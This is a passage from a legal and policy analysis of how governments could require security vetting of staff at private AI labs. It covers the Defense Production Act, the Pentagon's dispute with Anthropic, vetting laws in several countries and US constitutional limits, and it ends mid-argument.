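The power to demand information under the Defense Production Act is a more serious possibility. The president may require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony from anyone when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. President Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights.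 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

A new order could ask each lab to name everyone with access to its weights so that intelligence agencies could check those people, as the October bill from Gillibrand and Banks might do for large Pentagon vendors. Unlike the bill, the order would apply to the test lab, and it could cover all 600 people in the sensitive group without the lab's consent. As with the vetting offer in the June memorandum, officials could not make the lab remove anyone.

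A demand for employees' names for counterintelligence checks is only weakly linked to the Act's purpose. Questions about computing capacity or security budgets serve that purpose because a president needs to know what industry can produce before he can direct it. The government could learn almost as much about industrial capacity from job titles and headcounts as from names. A court might also want clearer authority from Congress before accepting such a use of the Act.

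The government could get further by offering money in return for staff checks. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was spending a $1 billion fund under the Act, including $42 million for a gas pipeline. If a lab sought similar money to power a data centre, officials could ask for staff checks in the funding agreement.

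The Act's provision on voluntary agreements, which is also permanent, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved plan. Labs could use it to adopt common vetting standards or to warn each other about people dismissed for stealing secrets. Without that defence, rivals that shared do-not-hire lists would take a real legal risk. The test lab could decline to join, but its security team would then miss the warnings.

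### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026 but did not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

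On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of its products. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its usage restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats that day. Hegseth demanded a change to the terms of use and did not ask Anthropic to vet its staff.

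Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act could do what Hegseth wanted. The day after the meeting, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depended on exactly what the government demanded, and that the Act's ambiguities helped both sides. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth made a formal risk finding on 3 March. The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

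On 27 August the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under the first law. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that only days earlier Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

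The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court had refused in April to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

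On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

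If the September ruling stands, officials could try the same threat to get staff vetted, and they might have a stronger case than they had against Anthropic. The 2018 law covers sabotage and data theft, and a foreign agent on a vendor's staff could commit either. But both laws require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A vendor could argue that the Pentagon should ask it to restrict access before banning its product.

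The threat would hurt the test lab much less, because it has no Pentagon contract to lose. Suppose defence contractors provide 5 per cent of its revenue. Under the designation that the appeals court upheld, they would have to keep its models out of Pentagon systems but could still use them for other work. Lin struck down the broader ban on doing any business with the company. Losing part of that 5 per cent would probably hurt the lab less than losing researchers over a compulsory background check. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June would frighten its managers more.

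## Other countries' laws for vetting private staff

American officials usually need leverage over a private company, such as a contract, a pending merger or a licence, to get it to vet its staff. Several other governments can order the checks directly. Their laws differ mainly in what makes a worker subject to vetting.

| Country | What triggers a check | Who decides | Needs a government contract? |
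|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Access to designated government information | Government | Yes |
| Canada | Access to listed military, missile or space goods, or data about them | The company, for most staff | No |
| United Kingdom | A job named in a nuclear site's security plan | Government | No |
| Netherlands | A job that a minister has designated | Government | No |
| France | Work inside a protected zone, in person or remotely | The company, but a ministry can veto | No |

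To compare these countries' laws, suppose the test lab had developed in each country, with 600 people who have access to model weights or unreleased models, 360 of them citizens of that country and 240 foreigners.

### Japan: access to government information

Japan's system is the closest to the American contract program. Its older secrets law covers only highly sensitive government information, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024). In May 2024, Japan's parliament added a lower tier for economic matters with the *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024). The Act took effect on 16 May 2025. It covers information linked to subjects such as critical infrastructure and advanced semiconductors, according to APP's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* (2025).

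In Japan, a government agency designates information it holds as protected and can then share it with a company it has approved as an "eligible contractor". The company's employees go through the same investigation as civil servants. The Cabinet Office looks at matters including their jobs, criminal records, foreign travel and drinking habits. Critics call these checks an invasion of privacy. Employees can refuse the investigation, but then they cannot see the information. Anyone who discloses it without permission faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 5 million yen, or both.

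If another agency has assessed a person within the past ten years, a new agency can rely on that result without investigating again, according to the Japanese government's *Summary of the Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic*.

The Act would not cover the test lab today, because the lab owns its weights and holds no designated information. A ministry could change that by sharing, for example, a classified warning about attempts to steal chip designs or models. The lab would have to agree, and the ministry would clear only the few people who needed to read the warning.

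### Canada: whoever holds a listed object

Canada's Defence Production Act requires anyone who examines, possesses or transfers controlled goods in Canada to register with the federal government, according to the Government of Canada's *Guideline on Controlled Goods Program registration*. The duty does not depend on a contract, so a machine shop in Ontario that makes a part for a fighter jet must register even if its only customer is another private company.

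Controlled goods include military equipment, missile parts, satellites and technical data such as blueprints, according to *How do I get a security clearance*, a guide from the Canadian Commercial Corporation, a government-owned export agency. Registration is free, but holding controlled goods without registering is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Canada is unusual in having companies do the vetting. Each company appoints a "designated official", normally one of its own employees, who takes a free government course and then assesses her colleagues. According to the Government of Canada's *Guideline for designated officials*, she judges how likely each one is to pass controlled goods to someone unauthorized. Under an older policy from 2006, she checks references, criminal history, past homes and jobs, and education. The main exception is temporary foreign workers, whom the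 government assesses itself.

The company must send the government a report on the employees it has assessed and must consider any recommendations the government makes about high-risk ones. An employee who refuses the assessment cannot work with the goods.

Vetting by a company's designated official is cheap and quick, but it is weak against espionage. The official cannot search intelligence records, and she may have to rule on a top engineer whom her chief executive wants to keep.

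An AI developer would come under Canada's Controlled Goods Program if it held listed data, such as missile designs a customer had supplied to train a model. Ordinary model weights are not on the list. The Government of Canada's *Controlled Goods Regulations* (2001) were last amended in 2016, before modern chatbots existed.

If Canada added the weights of advanced models to the list, the 90 people at the test lab who can copy them would need an assessment. The other 510 can only send queries to unreleased models, and officials would have to decide whether that counts as "examining" the weights. American export officials faced a similar problem when they tried to treat the use of a model as the release of technology.

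### United Kingdom: a licensed industry

Britain vets civil nuclear workers much as the United States does, but in Britain the government decides whom to approve. A nuclear site's operator writes a security plan that specifies which staff need investigation, and the regulator approves the plan. Regulation 9 of the *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* requires the operator to ensure that the Secretary of State has approved each of those people as suitable. Anyone who refuses or fails the check cannot do the job.

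The Office for Nuclear Regulation is responsible for vetting a workforce of about 63,000, which makes it the third largest vetting authority in the UK, according to its *Protective security specialism*. This is a far larger scale than any AI lab would need.

The regulations also protect sensitive nuclear information. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance document *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2013) defines this as covering marked material that the industry generates through its own activities, as well as material it receives from the government. American officials generally cannot classify a private firm's research unless the government owns, commissioned or controls it. The British regulations have no such requirement, but they apply only to nuclear work.

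The regulations do not cover the test lab. They were made under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which gives ministers this power over the nuclear industry alone, so ministers would need a new Act to extend it to AI. A lab that used its models to develop uranium enrichment methods might come under the information rules, as it might under the Atomic Energy Act in the United States.

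### Notification under the Official Secrets Act

Britain also has a secrecy law that is easy to confuse with vetting. Section 1 of the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for members of the intelligence services to disclose information about security or intelligence without authority. A minister can extend this rule to someone outside the services by written notice if the person's work is connected with the services and the minister believes that national security requires the notice. The notice lasts five years and can be renewed.

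Notification involves no background check and requires neither a contract nor the person's consent. Once notified, she can be imprisoned for up to two years if she discloses security or intelligence information she received through her work. She remains liable for disclosing that information after the notice ends.

If five of the test lab's researchers spent part of their week with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, measuring how well the lab's models can break into networks, a minister could notify them immediately. The Act would then cover what they learned about GCHQ's methods, but probably not the lab's ordinary training recipes, which are not information about security or intelligence. The minister could not notify their 595 colleagues, who would have no connection with the services. No AI developer appears to have said publicly that ministers have notified its staff.

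Germany's Security Clearance Check Act provides for checks on people in sensitive posts at vital facilities, including private ones, to prevent sabotage. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires many infrastructure operators to identify their critical workers and manage the risks they pose. Operators can choose to use a government background check for this.

### Netherlands: a job that a minister names

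Under the Dutch Security Investigations Act, a minister can designate a post as a *vertrouwensfunctie*, or position of confidence, if the person holding it could harm national security. The post can be in a private company. Many jobs at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, are designated this way.

In the Netherlands, the minister responsible for the sector makes the designation with the agreement of the interior minister. The employer cannot start the process. In a 1996 debate in the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, a speaker noted that the employer supplies information only when the minister asks for it. In the American contract program, by contrast, a company has to put forward its own employees.

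The Dutch government has said that ministers should consider designating a post only when the employer has taken every other reasonable security measure and a risk remains. A guideline from October 2014 sets out this approach. Designating posts, reviewing them and adjusting the list can take several years.

Once a post is on the list, an employer can fill it only with someone who has a "certificate of no objection". Getting one requires a security investigation, usually by the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), which looks at the person's weak points in relation to that job. A person who is refused a certificate can contest the decision.

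The Dutch certificate normally lapses when its holder changes job or employer. KLM and Schiphol raised this with the government because aviation workers often move between employers at the same airport, and the government opened a public consultation on changing the rule. AI researchers also change companies often, so the same rule would require frequent repeat investigations. Another amendment, explained in the Dutch government's *Wijziging van de Wet veiligheidsonderzoeken*, gave ministers a basis for charging employers for the checks.

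A bill published by the Dutch government would go further by letting ministers designate whole locations, where every job would count as a position of confidence. In answers to parliament in July 2025, ministers said they would not publish the designations and would tell only the sectors or companies concerned. They also described a check involving the economic affairs minister that requires the person's consent, though that minister could attach consequences to a refusal.

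Of the five countries, the Netherlands has the existing law that best fits an AI developer. A minister who believed that the loss of model weights would harm national security could designate the 90 posts at the test lab whose holders can copy the weights. This would require neither the lab's consent nor new legislation.

The lab's foreign staff could also apply for certificates, but the Dutch service can refuse one when it cannot find out enough about the applicant's past. A Canadian researcher would probably pass more easily than a Chinese one, because Dutch investigators can ask Canadian authorities for help.

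The last-resort rule would probably cause disputes. A lab that already required two people to approve any copying of weights could argue that the remaining risk was too small to justify designation. No Dutch minister appears to have announced a designation at an AI developer.

### France: a place that a minister closes off

The French government's *Décret no 2011-1425* (2011) created *zones à régime restrictif*, or restricted-access zones, to protect places where sensitive research happens. A minister can declare a building, a laboratory or one floor of offices to be such a zone, in a private company or a university. The ministry must then give an opinion on everyone who wants to work there.

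**Creating a zone.** Officials begin by assessing how sensitive the research is. The French government's *Instruction interministérielle relative à la mise en œuvre du dispositif de protection* (2025) tells them to score a research unit from 0 to 3 on each of four risks:

1. harm to France's economic and scientific interests;
2. help to a foreign country's conventional forces, or harm to France's own;
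3. the spread of weapons of mass destruction;
4. terrorism.

If the total is above zero and the unit works in a protected sector, the minister can consider a zone. The government deliberately keeps the list of protected sectors broad. Because economic harm counts, a commercial AI lab with no military work could qualify. The minister is supposed to act only on an established risk of theft or diversion, and to make the zone no larger than necessary.

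The minister normally asks the company to apply for a zone. If the company ignores repeated requests, the minister can create one anyway by an order that binds the company. Officials need the company's permission to visit its premises, and a private firm has to supply information only under an agreement with the ministry. A lab that opposed a zone could therefore leave the minister with little information, but it could not veto the decision.

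Some zones come from bargains familiar to American officials. A company may have accepted a zone in return for approval of a foreign investment or a public grant.

Each worker fills in a form, which the company passes to the ministry. The ministry can ask for the worker's foreign trips over the past five years, previous address, spouse's nationality and employer, and parents' nationalities. It can also order a security investigation. The company learns only whether the investigators' conclusion was favourable.

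The instruction counts remote access as access and gives the example of a researcher who uses a supercomputer from another location. An engineer who worked on protected weights from home would therefore need the same approval as one who worked in the office.

The French government's *Décret no 2024-430 du 14 mai 2024* (2024), in force since January 2025, requires the company to refuse anyone on whom the ministry gives an unfavourable opinion. If the ministry doesn't respond within two months, the opinion is treated as unfavourable. The company does not have to give the applicant reasons. The applicant can ask for the decision to be reconsidered or challenge it before an administrative judge within two months. An American contractor's employee would get a written statement of reasons before any hearing, so the French applicant's case is much harder to prepare.

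Approval lasts up to five years. During that time the employee must report changes in her ties to foreign states, companies and people, including regular trips, contracts and prizes. The minister can withdraw a favourable opinion at any time.

A person who enters a zone without authorization risks six months in prison and a €7,500 fine. A company that breaks the access rules faces a minor-offence fine of at most a few thousand euros. That amount would matter little to a large AI developer, though its managers might worry more about losing public funding or goodwill.

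**Has France used this on an AI developer?** In May 2026, France had nearly 1,700 zones in more than 400 establishments, according to Senator Muriel Jourda's report for the French senate, *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Jourda 2026). Most were in universities and research bodies, but some were in private companies, including start-ups. The report does not name any of the companies.

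The French government does not publish the orders that create zones. The rules require signs at every physical entrance, at least A3 in size and visible day and night, so a visitor to a French AI company could learn of a zone from the signs. No private AI developer appears to have been publicly identified as having one.

The nearest known case is Inria, the national computer science institute, which does a lot of AI research. Inria planned to turn all its research centres into zones during 2026, according to *Amendement N°636*, by the members of parliament Bénard, Bourouaha and colleagues (2026), which relied on a trade union for this claim. The union also estimated that the number of laboratories in zones was growing by 20 per cent a year. The amendment called for a government report on the system's effects, but the National Assembly rejected it.

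The computer science section of the Conseil National des Universités, a national academic body, has also objected. In its *Motion relative aux Zones à Régime Restrictif (ZRR)* of March 2026, it complained that the economic criterion covers much of its field. It also complained about security approval for hiring, supervised visits and restrictions on publications. However, the national rules impose no general control on publications, though a laboratory's own regulations can provide for an internal review in exceptional cases.

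If a minister drew a zone around the test lab's offices and the servers that hold its weights, the ministry would treat all 600 people as approved when they first applied, because they had access before the zone existed. Officials would then review their files and could withdraw approval from individuals. None of the 240 foreigners would lose access automatically, whereas an American clearance requirement would exclude almost all of them on the first day.

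New recruits would get no such benefit. The lab could not sign a contract for a job in the zone until it had authorized the recruit. Authorization could take two months or more, and a candidate with offers from London and San Francisco might not wait that long.

The zone would cover only the premises and networks the minister had included, so a copy of the weights in a data centre outside it would stay unprotected until the minister extended the zone.

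### France's new rules for people who leave

Access checks don't stop a researcher from resigning and taking her knowledge to a foreign employer. Article 33 of France's *Loi n° 2026-791*, signed in August 2026, addresses this from January 2027. It applies to experienced people with critical knowledge who work in zones created because of terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers are exempt.

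For five years after leaving, such a person must tell the minister before taking paid work in a protected field for a foreign state or company. The minister can object if there is a serious risk that she would reveal dangerous knowledge and that this would harm the nation's fundamental interests, but must first give her a chance to respond. If she ignores the rule, the new contract is void and she faces up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. Work for governments and companies in the European Union and its close trading partners, such as Norway and Switzerland, is exempt, unless someone from outside those countries controls the company.

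Jourda expects the rule to cover between 2,000 and 4,000 people. Officials told her that adding zones with only economic or conventional military risks would have multiplied the number by ten. The rule could therefore cover a zone created at an AI lab because the lab's models could help design biological weapons, but not one created for economic reasons.

The French government copied the idea from a 2023 rule for military personnel, which followed press reports that Chinese-controlled companies were recruiting former Western fighter pilots. Officials told Jourda that known cases of such recruitment had since stopped. But those officials administer the rule and have an interest in its success, and recruits evading it would try to avoid detection.

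Article 35 of the same law gives the government additional powers for the duration of a "national security alert," which it can declare because of a grave and current threat. It can designate companies whose disruption could seriously endanger the economy, society or national security, then require an investigation and official authorization for access to their networks and systems, including remote access. An AI company that ran services for hospitals and banks could plausibly be designated.

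### China's limits on foreign travel

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. The requirement reportedly covers people doing advanced work that the state considers strategically important. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) noted the same day that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

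The practice seems to have begun by March 2025, when DeepSeek staff started handing their passports to their employer, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The stated reason was that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. Managers sometimes present the arrangement as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, so an employee may not know whom to ask for an exception. No source identifies a published law that sets out who is covered or how to appeal.

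The Chinese restrictions apply to people who already have access, because of what they know, even if they have done nothing wrong. Vetting assesses whether a person is safe enough to get access, and someone who fails can usually take another job and travel freely. The restrictions might stop a foreign company from recruiting a researcher at a conference in Singapore, but not an employee in Hangzhou from selling files over the internet.

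The French rule on foreign jobs is also meant to keep knowledge in the country, but it has published criteria and a time limit, gives people the right to be heard and to appeal to a court, and leaves them free to travel.

### What a US statute could borrow

The Dutch approach settles whom to check, which American hazard law leaves open. If Congress let an official designate posts, the official could choose the 90 at the test lab whose holders can copy weights and leave out the other 510. A last-resort test like the Dutch one would reward labs for tightening their own controls, since a lab that cut the number of people able to copy weights to 40 would have only 40 posts to designate. Congress would need to set a deadline, though, because labs would release several generations of models during a process that took several years.

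Security plans like Britain's could be used to decide which posts need vetting. Each lab would propose a list of posts, and a regulator would approve it or send it back. Labs know their own systems better than officials do, and a plan is easier to update than a statute. The regulator would need its own technical staff, or it would end up approving whatever the labs proposed.

Congress could adopt France's definition of access, which includes remote access, and its rule for existing staff. A law modelled on nuclear secrecy would bar all 600 people from the weights until investigators had finished vetting them. The French rule would let them keep working while officials checked the riskiest files first. A spy already on staff would also keep her access for some weeks, but the rule would not give her any new access.

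France also asks about foreign ties and requires people to report changes in them. The American pathogen and port checks do little to uncover such ties. A short list of questions about travel, family and foreign income would fill much of that gap without requiring the full clearance questionnaire.

Two French rules would work poorly in the United States. If silence counted as refusal, an agency with a backlog could stop a lab from hiring by not responding. If agencies could refuse without giving reasons, people could not correct mistakes such as a confusion of names. The American rules for nuclear plants are already better, since workers get the reasons and a review.

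A trained company official, as in Canada, may be enough to vet the 510 people who can only query unreleased models. The official could check identity, employment history and references, and pass doubtful cases to the government. The government would check the 90 people with access to the weights, about 36 of whom would be non-citizens if non-citizens were spread evenly across both groups.

A Dutch certificate normally ends with the job, while another agency can rely on a Japanese assessment for up to ten years. Ten years is too long for people whom foreign intelligence services are trying to recruit, unless the government also monitors them continuously. If a result stayed valid for two or three years and moved with researchers between labs, investigators would avoid much of the repeat work.

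The French rule on leaving to work for foreign employers is the hardest to copy. The government deliberately limited it to a few thousand specialists in weapons-related fields. A general version for AI would restrict thousands of engineers whose knowledge is mostly commercial and goes out of date quickly. If Congress wanted such a rule, it could apply it only to people who had worked on a model's most dangerous capabilities, exempt jobs in allied countries as France does, and let it expire after a year or two.

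## Constitutional and employment-law limits in the United States

Congress could copy the best parts of these foreign laws, or a president could try to act without Congress. In either case, a lab or one of its employees would probably sue. A government lawyer defending compulsory clearances at AI labs could argue:

1. The president decides who may see information that matters to national security.
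2. An advanced lab's weights and some of its research are information of that kind.
3. Nobody has a right to a clearance, so a refusal takes nothing from an employee.
4. Courts leave refusals to the executive branch.
5. The government may therefore require clearances for the lab's staff.

This argument works fairly well for secrets that belong to the government but is much weaker for those that belong to a company, like the test lab's weights.

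### Who has to authorize a clearance requirement

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an aeronautical engineer who managed a Maryland company that built flight simulators and other equipment for the armed forces. In April 1953 the Navy told the company to keep him away from its classified work, so the company discharged him. He went to work as an architectural draftsman, and his pay fell from $18,000 a year to about $4,400.

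The Navy's case against Greene relied heavily on his former wife's communist sympathies and on what unnamed people had told investigators about him. The appeal board never met these people, and Greene could not question them. Board members asked about a rumour that his former wife slept on a board to "keep the common touch".

The Court ruled for Greene without deciding whether the procedure was constitutional. It held that officials could not use the procedure to deprive a man of his profession unless the president or Congress had explicitly authorized it, and neither had. The government cited several statutes, including section 798, the law against disclosing secrets about codes. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that these laws showed Congress knew that military secrets existed but hardly authorized a clearance programme. The same objection would apply if the NSA tried to base its proposed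 clearance rule for AI cryptographers on section 798.

A president could satisfy *Greene* by signing an explicit order, as Eisenhower did for contractors' employees in 1960. The Court left open whether a president can impose such a programme without Congress. That question matters little for contractors, who agree to the rules, but it is central for the test lab.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) suggests that the president cannot order security clearances at private AI labs without authorization from Congress. President Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. Under Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later courts have often followed, a president's power is strongest with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest against Congress's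 wishes. Congress has required vetting at reactors, pathogen laboratories and ports, but not at AI labs, so the president's power to order clearances at a private AI lab would be uncertain at best.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion from newer cases: no agency can now classify AI research, and Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. They rely on the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear permission from Congress to settle matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from pushing power companies away from coal. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

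The conclusion is probably right, but *Greene* supports it more securely than the major questions doctrine does. *Greene* directly concerns a private employee who lost his job over a clearance. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the major questions doctrine does not suit national security cases, and a judge might not consider vetting 600 people comparable to reorganizing electricity generation.

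### What a refusal takes from an employee

In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court held that Rachel Brawner, a cook, had no right to a hearing when the Navy barred her from the gun factory where her employer ran the cafeteria. The Court distinguished her case from Greene's because he had worked on a private company's property and had lost his profession, while she had worked on Navy property and could still cook elsewhere.

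A researcher at the test lab is in a position closer to Greene's than to Brawner's. She works in her employer's offices, and if every leading lab had to require clearances, being denied one would shut her out of her field. The government would then owe her a fair procedure.

In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), the Ninth Circuit held that the Coast Guard's procedure for screening merchant seamen denied them due process, although Congress had authorized the screening. During the Korean War, the Coast Guard had kept some seamen off ships without telling them exactly what they were accused of or who had accused them. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial judges in California, where several of the leading AI labs have their headquarters.

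Courts have accepted some secret evidence. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), two Saudi pilots lost their American licences after officials judged them a security risk. The pilots saw only the unclassified part of the case against them, and an appeals court upheld the decision after reading the rest in private. A law for AI labs would probably survive a constitutional challenge if it gave each person a summary of the concerns, a chance to answer, and a judge who could read the full file. Citizens and permanent residents might be entitled to more procedural protection than the pilots, who lived abroad.

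The Constitution also limits the grounds for refusal. In United States v. Robel (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a 1950 ban on Communist Party members working in defence plants because it covered members who did not share the party's illegal aims and workers whose jobs were not sensitive. The Court added that Congress could write a narrower law to keep dangerous people out of sensitive posts. A rule barring members of a Chinese alumni association from all AI work would have the same faults as the 1950 ban, but a rule that asked the 90 people able to copy weights about payments from foreign governments would not.

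The questions asked in a clearance investigation are unlikely to be unconstitutional in themselves. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), employees at a NASA laboratory run by a California university objected to a background check that covered drug treatment and asked their references open-ended questions. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the check. However, the Court gave the government more freedom because it was checking people who worked on its own projects.

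### How little courts examine refusals

The Navy denied Thomas Egan, a labourer at a missile submarine base, a security clearance because of old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing his appeal could not review the Navy's decision to deny him a clearance. The Court left predictions about who might leak secrets to the executive branch unless Congress specifically provides otherwise.

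Lower courts have extended this rule. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., used it to reject an FBI agent's claims under the Constitution and a discrimination statute. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the actual rule, that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to limit the president's power over clearances, was narrower than much of the reasoning. In April 2026, another appeals court rejected the claim of a disabled job applicant who said the government had delayed his clearance to punish him for earlier complaints (Bloomberg Law's *Disability Discrimination/Retaliation (7th Cir.)* (2026)).

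*Egan* supports the government lawyer's fourth step only for decisions about the government's own secrets, because the Court based its deference on the president's power to control access to information the government holds. The test lab's researchers already have lawful access to weights the government has never owned, and they would be asking to keep that access.

If Congress required background checks without calling the result a clearance, judges would probably review refusals as they review most agency decisions, requiring officials to show a reasonable basis in the record. A background check with ordinary court review is much safer for employees than a clearance.

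### Clearances as political punishment

In 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, in an order that also targeted 14 other people (Associated Press, 2025). That December, Judge Amir Ali blocked the order as it applied to Zaid. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, Ali found that the order was probably retaliation for Zaid's work and had probably denied him due process, since officials had publicly called him disloyal and shut him out of his profession without any procedure. Ali distinguished *Egan* because he was reviewing how the government had acted, not whether Zaid could be trusted with secrets.

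The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ruling followed others in favour of four law firms: Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Trump had suspended their lawyers' clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and required government contractors to disclose any dealings with them (Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*). Paul Clement, who argued for the firms on appeal, said one Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review. The government then suspended it along with all others at the firm, including those of people about to serve as military reserve officers (The Texas Lawbook).

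The government argues that courts may not second-guess the president's decisions about who sees classified material (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026)). In January 2026 it said it would restore Zaid's clearance during the appeal, but it did not rule out agencies trying to revoke it again (Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*). At the May hearing in the law firms' cases, one of the three judges, Neomi Rao, questioned whether precedent allowed the court to resolve the clearance dispute at all (Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization that supports Zaid, lists his appeal as argued on 14 May and awaiting decision.

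These cases matter for AI labs because an official who controlled clearances could end a researcher's career without charging her with anything. If she lost her clearance for publicly accusing the government of misusing her lab's model, she might have no case under *Lee*, even if she could prove that was the reason. The danger is real, as judges have already disagreed about whether the Pentagon lawfully designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a public quarrel.

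Open Casebook's *Security Clearances and Background Investigations* describes how clearances have become general tests of suitability for government-related work. An AI clearance could change in the same way, and companies with nothing sensitive to protect might ask for one because it looks good on a résumé.

Congress could reduce the danger by writing several protections into any vetting law:

- Officials would decide each case individually under published criteria, which would rule out suspending a whole company's staff at once.
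- They could not count political opinions, lawful protest, union activity or reports of wrongdoing against anyone. Congress already forbids agencies to revoke clearances as revenge on whistleblowers.
- An agency that buys from the lab or is in a dispute with it would not make the decision.
- Courts could hear constitutional claims. *Lee* requires Congress to say this clearly, so a single sentence in the statute might be the most valuable protection of all.
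- Employees wrongly kept from their work would receive their lost pay. The Pentagon was already reimbursing some contractors' employees for this in the 1950s, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Greene*.

These protections would also help the government in court. The judges who ruled against it in 2025 objected mainly to the lack of any individual process and to the government's motive.

### Can the government make private research secret?

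A clearance requirement applies only where there is secret information to protect, and declaring a private company's research secret raises a free-speech problem. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

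In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had met this standard and ordered *The Progressive*, a small magazine, not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. About six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction, or the Atomic Energy Act's rule that nuclear information is secret from its creation, was constitutional.

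The government has a much easier case against someone who has agreed to secrecy. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to when he joined. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all his profits, even though it had not claimed that the book contained classified information. If the test lab took the small classified contract, its 20 engineers would sign secrecy agreements, and *Snepp* would support enforcing them, but the other 580 people in the sensitive group would have no such agreement with the government.

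Courts in the 1990s also considered whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program without the required export licence. In 1999 an appeals court panel in California ruled that the licensing rules were a prior restraint on source code, the form of a program that people can read. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court in Ohio agreed that source code is protected speech, but said judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

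Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI. Mark was a fellow at an AI safety programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to restrict dangerous AI. They argue in these steps:

1. Engineers write, discuss and teach training methods, so the First Amendment probably protects them.
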